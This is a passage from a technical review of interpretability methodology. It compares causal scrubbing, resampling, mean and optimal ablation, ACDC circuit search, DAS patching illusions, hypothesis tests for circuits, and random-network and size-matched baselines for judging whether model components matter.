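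This is already a coarse form of conditional resampling. If $v(x)$ is the value that the explanation assigns to component $A$ on input $x$, the replacement is a draw from

$$P\big(A(X) \mid v(X) = v(x)\big).$$

When $v$ is the same for every input, the draw is ordinary marginal resampling. A more detailed $v$ restricts the draw to inputs that resemble the reference more closely. In indirect object identification, for instance, one explanation might be that an S-inhibition head represents only whether the repeated name came first or second. The replacement would then come from another prompt with the names in the same order.

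The CRT conditions on the exact values of all the other features, whereas causal scrubbing conditions on what the component itself supposedly represents, so they test different hypotheses. A failed scrub suggests that the component carries information beyond $v$ that affects the loss, or that the explanation is wrong elsewhere.

Drawing from the dataset avoids modelling a distribution, but it requires inputs that match exactly. Redwood Research points out that web text probably contains only one sequence with a particular first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and a particular surname at 13, 46 and 234. If the only match is the reference input, the swap changes nothing and that part of the explanation goes untested. A CRT likewise has no power when the other features determine the one under test.

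### Reasons for resampling

Researchers who call a component unimportant usually mean that it carries no task-relevant information about the particular input. They rarely mean that the model would work with any value in its place. Resampling the component's value tests the first claim fairly directly, because it keeps the values in their usual range and removes only their connection to the input.

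The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* gives three reasons for preferring resampling to zero or mean ablation. The first is that zeros and means can be values that the component never takes. If a component's activations lie on a ring, for example, their mean is in the empty middle, where training has not constrained what the model does.

The measured effect of mean ablation can be arbitrary. Suppose a model happens to predict larger values when an irrelevant component is set to its mean. Mean ablation will then make the component look useful on data where the model's predictions are already too high, and harmful on data where they are too low.

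The third reason is that zero ablation removes variation the model may depend on. A model might normally compute its answer from modules M1 and M2, but have learned to fall back on M3 when M2 outputs zero. Zero-ablating M2 would switch on this backup and make M2 look irrelevant. Resampling would instead give M2 a normal-looking but wrong value, so the backup would stay off and performance would fall.

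### How much loss an explanation recovers

Redwood Research scores an explanation by the share of the loss that it recovers:

$$\frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{model}}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{model}}$ is the model's normal loss, $L_{\text{scrubbed}}$ is the loss after all the swaps, and $L_{\text{shuffled}}$ is the loss when the researcher shuffles the correct labels among the model's outputs. The response is the dataset's label. A score of 100% means that scrubbing left the average loss unchanged, though scores can exceed 100% or be negative.

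One experiment used a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. Redwood Research proposed that two heads check for equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and an opening one at the start, while a third checks that no closing parenthesis comes too early. The explanation scored 88% when it also described how the first two heads get their information, and 84% when it described this for the third head instead. With both descriptions, the score fell to 72%, because a more specific explanation permits more swaps and has more chances to be wrong.

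The other experiment concerned induction, in which a model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts B after the next A. The simplest account of how a two-layer model does this recovered only 35% of the loss. Redwood Research then revised the account to let the induction heads compare three consecutive tokens and to include some other pathways, and it recovered 86%.

This is a strength of causal scrubbing, which showed that the simple account many researchers had found convincing left out most of what mattered. But the test only compares average losses and has no error rate. The shuffling test for p-values measured how surprising the real result was against the whole spread of shuffled results, whereas here the shuffled loss only sets the zero point of the scale. A confidence interval for the scrubbed loss would capture sampling noise, but not how often a false explanation scores 86%.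 The score also isn't adjusted for the number of explanations a researcher tried before reaching it.

One of the method's authors reached a similar view a few months later, writing of such scores, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." The author suggested using the score to search for explanations, then judging those explanations by whether they help with another task, such as constructing inputs that fool the model.

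### False explanations that pass

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tested causal scrubbing on small programs whose workings are known. One added four digits in a fixed order, and the researchers scrubbed 24 explanations of it, one for each possible order. Correct explanations had a loss of zero, and the loss rose as more of the order was wrong, up to a baseline of 68.2 for shuffled labels.

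Other false explanations passed, because improvements on some inputs cancelled damage on others. In one case, the correct answer was the sum of a list whose last entry was always $+1$ or $-1$. The program returned the sum plus 2, so its average error was 2. The false explanation was that the program ignores the last entry, which allows scrubbing to resample it:

| Original last entry | Resampled last entry | Share of cases | Error after scrubbing |
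|---|---|---|---|
| $+1$ | $-1$ | 25% | 0 |
| $-1$ | $+1$ | 25% | 4 |
| Either | Unchanged | 50% | 2 |

The average error is still 2, so the explanation recovers 100% of the loss. The researchers recommend looking at the loss on individual inputs. Using the program's own output as the response, instead of the loss, would also reveal the problem. Scrubbing moves that output by 2 in half of the cases, so the average change would be 1.

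However, the appendix to *Causal scrubbing* argues that researchers who use the model's own output have to explain whatever noise the model produces, even when the network is untrained and does nothing interesting.

Causal scrubbing also can't distinguish between two algorithms that give the same answers. An explanation that part of a model sorts a list will pass whichever sorting method the model uses. If two features are strongly correlated in the dataset, a researcher can also mistake a detector of one for a detector of the other with little effect on the explanation's score. Conditional tests handle such pairs poorly too, but they detect neither feature, while causal scrubbing may accept an explanation that names the wrong one.

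### What ACDC's threshold leaves uncontrolled

Causal scrubbing needs an explanation to test. ACDC searches for a circuit automatically, with the model's own output as the response. If $G$ is the full graph and $H$ is the part that remains at some point in the search, ACDC deletes the next edge when

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau.$$

Here $H_{\text{new}}$ is the subgraph without the edge, and the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the subgraph's output probabilities are from the full model's, averaged over prompts. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit whose outputs match the full model's less closely.

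The threshold limits the damage from each deletion, but not the total damage, which the researcher has to measure afterwards, or the number of false edges. The measured damage depends on which prompts are in the dataset, so it can exceed the threshold by chance even when the deleted edge is unimportant. If one in a thousand of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges were kept this way, the circuit would gain about 32 false edges, equal to nearly half of the 68 that ACDC found for the task with years.

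ACDC can also miss important edges. GPT-2 small has "negative" heads that lower the score of the correct name. When Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC with the logit difference as its measure, it never recovered these heads, because deleting them improves the model's measured performance on the task. With the KL divergence, it found them only at very small thresholds. In another experiment, the order in which ACDC visited the edges changed the result.

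### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson have a different worry about resampling, that a replacement value can itself do harm. Lucas Janson, who co-wrote this defence of ablation, also co-wrote *Panning for Gold*, which introduced the conditional randomization test.

They ask how well the model could have done without the component. They call a method a total ablation if the replacement value is independent of the input. Zero ablation, mean ablation and marginal resampling all qualify. Matched counterfactuals don't, because the altered prompt keeps most of the original's words. By the same definition, conditional resampling isn't a total ablation either, because it draws the replacement based on the other components' values, which depend on the input.

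Replacing a component's value can damage the output through deletion, which removes information the output depended on, or through spoofing, which inserts misleading information. Spoofing can make the model process the input as if it were a different one, or give it contradictory signals that did not occur in training.

Li and Janson illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. If the classifier only lost that information, it should give each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If the component instead takes its value from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 1 and the loss is infinite. Marginal resampling does this half the time when the inputs are equally common. The replacement is a normal value of the component, so keeping activations within their usual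 range doesn't prevent spoofing.

Optimal ablation replaces the component with the constant that does the least damage. For a constant $a$, let

$$g(a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X, a),\, M(X)\big)\big],$$

and let $a^*$ be the constant that minimises $g$. No total ablation can have a smaller average loss gap than $g(a^*)$, and the proof takes only a few lines. Let $R$ be the replacement value in some total ablation, which may be random. Because $R$ is independent of $X$, knowing that $R = a$ doesn't change the distribution of $X$, so

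$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X, R),\, M(X)\big) \mid R = a\big] = g(a) \ge g(a^*).$$

Averaging over the possible values of $R$ gives

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[g(R)] \ge g(a^*) = \Delta_{\text{opt}}.$$

Li and Janson conclude that any excess over $\Delta_{\text{opt}}$ is entirely due to spoofing, because the optimal constant does less damage even though it gives the model no information about the input. They search for this constant by gradient descent, usually starting from the mean.

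### Results on indirect object identification

Li and Janson measured the gap for all 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks of GPT-2 small:

| Ablation | Average loss gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% |
| Marginal resampling | 0.0559 | 17.7% |
| Matched counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% |

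The theorem guarantees that the optimal gap is smaller than the first three, so only the size of the difference counts as evidence. If Li and Janson are right about spoofing, then spoofing causes more than 80% of the damage from marginal resampling for a typical component. Optimal ablation's ranking of the components was also the closest to the ranking from matched counterfactuals, with a rank correlation of 0.907. Li and Janson consider matched counterfactuals the best of the older methods, because two prompts that share most of their words give the model fewer contradictory signals.

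Counterfactual ablation needs pairs of prompts that line up word for word, which is often impossible. "Paris is a city in the country of" and "Paris is not a city in the country of" differ only by the word "not", but it shifts every later word by one position. Optimal ablation doesn't need matched prompts, so it should be easier to use on ordinary text.

Optimal ablation also makes small circuits look much better. When 1,000 edges were kept, the best circuits for indirect object identification had a loss 32% lower with optimal constants than with counterfactuals, and 88% lower than with marginal resampling. Under the other ablation methods, a search algorithm found circuits that were smaller than the one researchers had carefully built by hand and had 84% to 85% lower loss. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size was only 29% better than the manual one. Li and Janson take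 this as a sign that the older measures had been penalising good circuits for spoofing.

Redwood Research's third argument still applies, because optimal ablation also replaces the component with a constant. In the example with a backup module, the best constant for M2 would be the zero that switches on M3, and M2 would look nearly useless. That is the right answer to Li and Janson's question, since the model can do almost as well without M2. But the model does use M2, because changing M2 alone changes the output. Optimal ablation measures whether a model needs a component, so a low score doesn't show that the component is unused.

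Li and Janson describe their measure as a kind of test of the hypothesis that a component provides no relevant information for the task, and they treat a gap near zero as support for that hypothesis. They give no p-value or error rate. A guarantee in one direction would be fairly easy to add. On fresh prompts, the average loss with any fixed constant is an unbiased estimate of $g$ at that constant, and $g$ at that constant can't be below $g(a^*)$. An upper confidence limit for $g$ at that constant is therefore also an upper limit for the optimal gap, even if gradient descent found a poor constant. Researchers could use this limit to certify that a component is dispensable, but those who attribute behaviour to components mostly want to certify that a component is needed.

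### Patches that create an effect

Optimisation can also give misleading results. Many researchers now patch a single direction of an activation vector, because a concept may not correspond to any one neuron or head. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains such a direction to change the model's output in the intended way. Makelov and colleagues showed that the trained direction can change the output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

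A two-number activation is enough to show how. Suppose the activation is $(1, 0)$ on prompt A and $(-1, 0)$ on prompt B, and the rest of the model reads only the second number. The first number distinguishes the prompts but has no effect. The second would have an effect but never changes. Now patch from A into B along the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt2$. The patched activation is

$$(-1, 0) + \big(v^\top(1,0) - v^\top(-1,0)\big)\,v = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).$$

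The second number has moved from 0 to 1, so the output changes. The model never used the direction to carry the difference between the prompts, though this result makes it look as if it did. Patching the whole activation would give $(1, 0)$ and have no effect.

Makelov and colleagues found a direction of this kind in GPT-2 small, in an MLP layer that contributes very little to indirect object identification. Patching the direction still seemed to change the model's information about the positions of the names. They argue that such directions probably exist in every MLP layer between two components that pass a feature along. They also used DAS to find a direction that does seem to carry the position information, and they consider patches to the residual stream less prone to the problem.

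Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

More recent work supports part of each position. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) proved that the effects of patching an activation's perpendicular parts add up approximately to the effect of patching the whole activation. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction. In the example above, the other diagonal changes the output by $-1$, which cancels the $+1$. On film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching a DAS direction moved the answer three times as far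 as switching the entire input did.

Tanyel and Ayvaz found such excesses at most of the places they tested inside models, including some where patching the whole activation had no significant effect. This supports Makelov and colleagues' concern. But most of the excess disappeared when they trained DAS to match the effect of patching the whole activation instead of rewarding ever larger changes, which supports Wu and colleagues' view that the training method caused it. Researchers can check for the problem by patching the whole activation as well.

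Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal constants might also activate unused mechanisms, but they think this is unlikely for complex tasks because a model would waste capacity by keeping spare ones. This argument does not fully remove the concern, because the direction in the two-number example needs no spare mechanism, only an unused number that later layers happen to read. Still, the risk is smaller for optimal ablation. A constant carries no information about the input, and the search favours small effects, so errors would tend to make important components look unimportant rather than the reverse.

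### Scores that change with the method

Even without any training, a circuit's score depends heavily on how the researcher ablates everything outside it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. They then varied the procedure on the manual circuit for indirect object identification. Its original score was 87%, the share of the full model's logit difference that the circuit kept on its own.

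Ablating edges instead of whole components raised the median score well above 100%, even though ablating edges matches the original hypothesis more closely. Scores were lower with marginal resampling than with mean ablation, and lower when ablating at every word position than at only the positions the circuit leaves out. The averages hid large differences between prompts, with a few scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Those extremes probably come from prompts where the full model barely prefers either name, so the score's denominator is close to zero.

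Miller and colleagues argue that the correct circuit depends on the choice of ablation. They studied a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that reports what fraction of the letters so far are "x". One edge carries only the position of each letter, which is the same for every input. Resampling leaves that information intact, so the edge looks unnecessary, but zero ablation destroys it and the transformer fails. Conmy and colleagues had counted the edge as part of the true circuit but searched with resampling, so they recorded an error when the search left it out. Once Miller and colleagues defined the true circuit to match the ablation, ACDC and two other search algorithms recovered it perfectly.

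For indirect object identification, zero ablation measures the contribution of the components that make the model produce a name at all. Mean ablation leaves this contribution out because it preserves the components' average effect across the prompts. An optimal constant fitted to these prompts can preserve that effect too. So optimal ablation is the best total ablation for a given set of prompts, but its results don't carry over to a different set.

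### Benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Interventions are now the standard way to score methods for locating something inside a model. Tanyel and Ayvaz describe three benchmarks that use them: CausalGym, RAVEL and MIB (2025). All three rank methods by how strongly or how often an intervention produces the intended output, and include patching the whole activation as a baseline. On CausalGym, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as that baseline. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute the lead to excess effects of the kind described above, so a high rank on CausalGym isn't good evidence that a method has found what the model uses.

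Circuit search has become faster, though not always better. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) replaced ACDC's edge-by-edge search with gradient descent on all edges at once, and applied it to a model with 13 billion parameters. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) used ACDC rather than EAP-IG, a faster method that estimates each edge's effect from gradients. In models with more than 160 million parameters, ACDC's circuits kept 79% to 99% of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG's circuits of the same size kept 2% to 15%. This gap is a strong reason to test edges by ablating them. It doesn't show how many of ACDC's edges are false, because a circuit can keep its accuracy while containing edges that do nothing.

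## The case for comparison with random circuits, random networks and same-size perturbations

To count the edges that do nothing, researchers need to know how much damage they would measure when ablating one. Several groups agree with statisticians that interpretability needs such a baseline, but they build it from the network itself. They compare a circuit with random circuits in the same model, a trained network with random networks of the same design, or an ablation with a meaningless change of the same size. None of these comparisons requires a model of how activations vary together.

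### Five tests for a circuit

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) proposed five hypothesis tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They score the model and the circuit by how well each does the task on each prompt, so the response depends on the dataset's label. A circuit is faithful if its scores are close to the full model's.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Desired result |
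|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the full model on 40% to 60% of prompts | Not rejected |
| Independence | With the circuit ablated, the model's scores are independent of the intact model's | Not rejected |
| Minimality | Removing a given edge changes the score more than removing a random extra edge does, over 90% of the time | Not rejected for any edge |
| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than a random circuit less than 90% of the time | Rejected |
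| Partial necessity | Ablating the circuit does more damage than ablating a random circuit at most 90% of the time | Rejected |

The minimality test needs examples of unnecessary edges, but nobody knows which edges are unnecessary. Shi and colleagues therefore add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges, and record the average absolute change in the score, repeating this 1,000 to 10,000 times. They call an edge of the original circuit unnecessary if removing it has a small effect by comparison. They apply the Bonferroni correction across all the edges they test.

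This test limits a different error from the one knockoffs limit. Its null hypothesis is that an edge is necessary, so a false positive occurs when a necessary edge is judged unnecessary. The test doesn't limit how many unnecessary edges remain in the circuit.

A researcher could limit the number of edges wrongly included in a circuit by reversing the null hypothesis, but would then have to correct for multiple comparisons across every edge the search considered. Suppose none of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges mattered, and a search kept the 68 with the largest measured effects. On the same prompts, each of the 68 would still beat more than 99% of random edges.

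### Results for six circuits

Shi and colleagues tested two circuits compiled from known programs and four that researchers had found in trained transformers. In the docstring task, a small model fills in the next variable name in a Python function's documentation. The percentages show how often each circuit outscored its full model.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
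| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail (3%) | Pass | Pass |
| Indirect object identification | Fail (24%) | Fail | Fail |
| Completing a later year ("greater-than") | Fail (7%) | Fail | Fail |
| Docstring | Fail (10%) | Fail | Unclear |

The docstring result is unclear because the paper contradicts itself. Its main results list the circuit as minimal, but its appendix reports that fewer than half of the edges can be distinguished from random ones.

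Failing the minimality test is informative, and a direct check supports this. When Shi and colleagues removed edges starting with the least important, the greater-than circuit stayed equally faithful after losing about half its edges, and the circuit for indirect object identification did so after losing about 20%.

Passing is weaker evidence, because a circuit passes the first three tests when they fail to reject the null hypothesis. With too few prompts, almost any circuit will pass. For example, a circuit that outscored the model on 5 of 20 prompts would pass the equivalence test with a p-value of about 0.13, but if it did so on 25 of 100, it would clearly fail. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure the power of the equivalence and independence tests. The induction circuit passed the independence test with a p-value of 0.669, but its dataset has just 40 text sequences.

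The equivalence test also doesn't account for the size of the differences, so a circuit that does far better than the model on half of the prompts and far worse on the rest would pass. A perfect copy of the model would fail because it never outscores the original. Shi and colleagues therefore couldn't run the test on the compiled circuits, whose outputs match the full model's exactly, and counted them as passing by design.

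The independence test doesn't condition on prompt length or anything else. If long prompts are harder for any network, the scores before and after ablation can be related for that reason alone. So rejecting independence doesn't necessarily support Shi and colleagues' interpretation that some information relevant to the task remains outside the circuit.

### Comparison with random circuits

The sufficiency test checks whether a circuit is faithful only because it is large. Shi and colleagues build each random circuit by adding random paths from input to output until it has a chosen number of edges. To pass, the circuit under test must be more faithful than at least 96 of 100 random circuits. The circuits for indirect object identification and greater-than passed even against random circuits with 90% of the full model's edges. The induction and docstring circuits passed against random circuits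 with 30% of the edges.

These circuits are clearly not random selections of edges, but the test doesn't account for the search that produced them. If a researcher drew 1,000 random circuits and kept the most faithful one, it would probably beat about 99.9% of new random circuits and pass the test. Passing therefore doesn't show that a circuit describes a mechanism.

All four circuits from trained transformers passed the partial necessity test against random circuits made from edges outside them, but the docstring circuit failed against random circuits drawn from the whole model. For indirect object identification and greater-than, ablating the entire model with matched counterfactuals did less damage than ablating the circuit alone. This may be because ablating everything amounts to running the model on the counterfactual prompt, while ablating only the circuit mixes signals from two prompts.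 If so, part of the damage comes from what Li and Janson call spoofing. With zero ablation, whole-model ablation no longer did less damage, which fits this explanation.

Tests based on averages can also miss prompts on which a circuit fails badly, as uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024). They ran three of the same circuits on a million pairs of prompts, using the second prompt in each pair to supply the activations outside the circuit. For indirect object identification, the KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's averaged 5.15 but reached 14.64. The worst cases often involved romantic objects, such as a kiss or a necklace. The greater-than circuit was more reliable, with a mean of 2.09 and a maximum of 5.31.

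Researchers can put a limit on such failures without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution. Let $x_p$ be the true $p$-th percentile of the divergence, and let $\hat x_p$ be the $\lceil (p+\epsilon)n \rceil$-th smallest of $n$ independent measurements. Then

$$P(\hat x_p \ge x_p) = F\big(\lceil (p+\epsilon)n \rceil - 1;\, n, p\big),$$

where $F$ is the cumulative distribution function of the binomial distribution. With 1,049 measurements, the value 99.5% of the way up the sorted list is at least the true 99th percentile with 95% probability. The remaining 1% of cases could still be arbitrarily bad.

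### Randomly initialised networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis, with no correction for multiple testing, found places in its brain whose activity predicted the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem, because many of its methods find plausible explanations in networks with random weights. The paper proposes this test:

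1. Apply the interpretability method to the trained network and compute a statistic $T$, such as the accuracy of a classifier or the faithfulness of a circuit.
2. Give a network of the same design random weights.
3. Apply the whole method to the random network and compute $T$ again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 $B$ times, and calculate the p-value as in the CRT, from the number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one.

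The paper's experiments use probes, simple models trained to predict a property of the input from a network's activations. The response is the dataset's label. For film-review sentiment, probes on every layer of BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomly initialised copies of BERT. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random networks.

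Probes on random layers can do well because these layers pass along information about the words themselves. In a third experiment, probes predicted the coordinates of places from Pythia-160m's representations of their names. Probes on the word embeddings, which the model computes before its first layer, explained about 45% of the variance. When the embeddings were kept but the later weights were randomised, probes on the last layer still explained about 38%. Probes on the trained model's final layers did significantly better.

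The test can therefore show that a probe does better than it would on a network with random weights, but not that the model uses the information the probe found. Failing the test doesn't mean that the information is absent, since BERT's activations do predict sentiment.

Comparison with a random network is also hard to apply to individual components. Latent 200 of a sparse autoencoder trained on one network has no counterpart in an autoencoder trained on a random network. The test can assess the total number of latents that a method selects, but it can't identify the false ones.

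Besides full randomisation, the paper suggests randomising one block of layers, rotating the activations, shuffling labels, or using a partly trained network. Several of these need at most one run of the model per draw. Twenty draws are enough for a p-value of $1/21$, just under 0.05, though correcting for testing many layers would require more.

### Four ways to be wrong

Random networks address only some of the errors that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* identifies. The paper distinguishes four failure modes:

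- **Estimation error** comes from limited data, random seeds and uncorrected multiple testing. The 1,638 latents expected to pass a 0.05 threshold by chance are an example.
- **Misspecification** means that even the best explanation of the allowed kind fits the network badly.
- **Non-identifiability** means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- **Estimand or claim mismatch** means that the researcher measured something other than what the conclusion is about, for instance whether activations predict sentiment when the claim is that the model uses them to compute it.

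Standard statistical methods, including knockoffs, deal with estimation error. The paper argues that comparisons like the random-network test deal with much of the mismatch. Neither approach solves what the paper considers the deepest problem, non-identifiability, which often arises when a network has redundant parts.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) froze parts of sparse autoencoders at random values and trained only the rest. When probes used five latents at a time, these partly random versions scored only 3% to 8% below fully trained ones. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used latents to detect how fine-tuning had changed a model, and detected the change just as clearly with random directions. The paper concludes that the change was real but was not evidence about the trained latents in particular.

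Knockoffs wouldn't reveal this, because random directions in activation space also carry information about sentiment, and a valid knockoff filter could correctly select many of them. These would be true discoveries about the labels, but they wouldn't show that the sparse autoencoder had found the model's own concepts. Running the same filter on latents from a partly random autoencoder would usefully extend Enkhbayar's experiment.

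### Perturbations of the same size

Ablation has a different baseline problem, because replacing a component's value changes the residual stream, and the model may be sensitive to any change of that size at that point. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, measured how much of the damage from ablation this sensitivity explains.

Their main subject, MambaVision-T, is an image classifier that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which process an image as a sequence. Mean ablation of a block with output $x$ and average output $\bar x$ adds $\Delta = \bar x - x$ to the residual stream. Kousar and Zia compared this with three alternatives:

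| Comparison | What it adds | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled channels | $\Delta$ with its coordinates in a random order | Total size and location |
| Sign flips | $\Delta$ with random coordinates multiplied by −1 | Size of every coordinate, and location |
| Resampling | The block's output on another image minus $x$ | Location, and the usual range of outputs |

If $\Delta = (3, 0, 0, -1)$, for example, shuffling might give $(0, -1, 3, 0)$. Both vectors have length $\sqrt{10}$, but the shuffled one no longer reflects what the block computed. The content effect is the accuracy under the shuffled change minus the accuracy under the real ablation. It is positive when the real ablation lowers accuracy more than the shuffled change does.

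The average content effect over the 12 blocks of MambaVision-T was −0.016 percentage points (90% confidence interval −0.044 to +0.016), measured on 50,000 images with ten shuffles per block. Ablating one attention block lowered accuracy by 1.13 points, which made it look like the most important block in the model, but shuffled changes of the same size lowered accuracy by 1.29 points on average. The block's high rank is therefore weak evidence of what it computes.

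Kousar and Zia set a margin of 0.10 points before the main runs and tested the null hypothesis that the average content effect lay outside it, rather than treating a non-significant difference as proof of no difference. A confidence interval entirely inside the margin rejects that hypothesis at the 5% level. Shi and colleagues could reverse the hypotheses in their equivalence test in the same way, so that a circuit would need positive evidence to pass.

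The method does find content effects in other models. In DeiT-Small, a classifier that uses only attention, real ablation of one layer reduced performance by 4.2 points more than the shuffled changes did. In Swin-T, another attention-only model, the largest such difference was 1.0. These single-layer figures shouldn't be compared with the average for MambaVision-T, because positive and negative effects partly cancel in an average. DeiT-Small's average effect was only −0.11. The comparable figure for MambaVision-T, its largest single-block effect, was 0.19.

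Ablating a block also did less damage in MambaVision-T, averaging 0.34 points, compared with 1.66 in Swin-T and 2.10 in DeiT-Small. To account for this, Kousar and Zia divided the typical content effect by the typical damage, after correcting for noise. This ratio was 0.20 for MambaVision-T, 0.24 for Swin-T and 0.91 for DeiT-Small, so MambaVision-T isn't unusual by this measure.

The comparisons also have weaknesses. Shuffling can put large values into channels that are normally small, and in the first layer of DeiT-Small it caused a drop of 10.1 points, compared with 1.4 for the real ablation. Sign flips avoid this problem but leave about half of the channels the same as in the real ablation. In MambaVision-T, the two methods gave nearly the same average.

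Resampling makes a larger change than mean ablation. For two independent inputs $X$ and $X'$, and a block with output $A$,

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert A(X') - A(X)\rVert^2 = 2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert A(X) - \mathbb{E}[A(X)]\rVert^2,$$

so the typical change is about $\sqrt 2$ times as large. Resampling did more damage than mean ablation in MambaVision-T, as it did in Li and Janson's study of GPT-2 small. Size may explain some of the damage that they attributed to spoofing.

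The shuffled comparison shows that researchers cannot tell what a block computes from its ablation score alone. It does not show that a block is unused or that its information is unnecessary. The real ablation removes the block's information, while the shuffled version leaves it in place and adds noise, so the two could do equal damage for different reasons. Some information may also be detectable only when researchers ablate several blocks together.

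Researchers have adapted the idea to language models. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) checks the effect of ablating a set of latents by also ablating random sets of other latents whose combined contribution to the residual stream has about the same length. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) studies steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. It compares each steering direction with random directions of the same length, directions computed from shuffled labels, and directions that disrupt unrelated prompts just as much. The real directions had an average effect of 0.124 on the paper's scale, and all three controls were near zero. Because each comparison used only 20 random directions, the paper treats the results for individual directions as descriptive, not as calibrated tests.

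### Coupling between attention heads

Sometimes a random baseline is easy to beat. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026), almost half of the connections between attention heads in GPT-2 small do so. The paper measures how well the directions that one head writes to the residual stream match the directions that a later head reads. If $W$ is the writing matrix and $R$ the reading matrix, the coupling is

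$$C = \frac{\lVert RW\rVert_F}{\lVert R\rVert_F\,\lVert W\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. An earlier head can affect a later head's queries or keys, which determine where it attends, or its values, which are the information it moves. The 144 heads therefore have 28,512 possible connections.

The theoretical null hypothesis is that one head's directions are randomly oriented relative to the other's. $C^2$ then averages exactly $1/d$, where $d$ is the dimension of the residual stream. In the simplest case, with one direction on each side, $C^2$ is the squared cosine between a fixed direction and a random one. This is equivalent to one squared coordinate of a random unit vector, and the $d$ squared coordinates add up to 1, so each averages $1/d$. Wang also derives the exact variance, which gives every connection a z-score, the number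 of standard deviations by which its $C^2$ exceeds the average under the null.

About 2% of connections had a z-score of at least 2 in a randomly initialised model, compared with 47% in trained GPT-2 small. The baseline works as intended, but it only rules out the claim that two heads are aligned no better than random directions, so it is too weak a test for choosing which connections to study.

Wang therefore uses an empirical null distribution, which comes from the observed scores. Each connection is compared with others of the same type between heads the same number of layers apart:

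$$z = \frac{C - \text{median}}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}},$$

where MAD is the median distance from the median. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal the standard deviation when the scores are normally distributed. After converting the z-scores to p-values, Wang applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at 5% and selects 1,051 connections, or 3.7%.

The new null hypothesis is that a connection is typical of its kind, so the 5% limit no longer covers connections aligned by chance. Many unselected connections are still far stronger than random ones. The limit also relies on most connections in each group being null, with normally distributed scores. Wang didn't use the method for connections from the token embeddings, because nearly every head reads them.

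Even a correct selection identifies only potential connections between heads. The calculation uses the model's weights but no prompts, so it can't show that one head passes information to another when the model runs.

### Assumptions in place of model-X

The model-X assumption requires researchers to estimate the distribution of activations. They don't have to do this for random weights, shuffled channels or random rotations, because they choose the distributions these come from. They can also draw as many examples as their resources allow.

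However, knowing the comparison distribution doesn't make the null hypothesis useful. The CRT's null hypothesis may well be true of some features, but the random-network test's null hypothesis is that the trained network is like another draw of random weights, which nobody believes. A low p-value in that test shows that the trained network scores unusually high on one statistic, but researchers have to argue separately that this supports their explanation.

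The minimality test by Shi and colleagues assumes that random extra paths are unnecessary. If some of them matter, the reference effects will be too large, and the test may misclassify necessary edges as unnecessary. If nearly all of them have no effect, even a trivial edge will look necessary. Shi and colleagues saw this with the docstring circuit, which their main results list as minimal even though they could remove a few of its edges without harm.

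None of these baselines can replace conditioning when the evidence comes from recorded activations. For example, a probe for prompt length could pass the random-network test even if prompt length doesn't help predict the model's errors once the distance between the two mentions of John is known. A CRT that conditions on that distance could detect this. With ablation, the more relevant concern is damage from the perturbation itself, so Kousar and Zia suggest using same-size comparisons in searches like ACDC before deciding which edges to delete.

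## Whether conditional independence matches what a model uses

Defenders of conditional tests and defenders of ablation partly talk past each other, because "this latent matters" can mean at least three things. Take a latent that is active on enthusiastic film reviews:

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| The latent predicts the label | Knowing its value helps someone guess whether the review is positive | Knockoffs with sentiment labels, as in Enkhbayar's study |
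| The latent predicts the model's output given the other features | Knowing its value helps someone guess the model's answer, even if they already have all the other features | A CRT with the model's output as the response |
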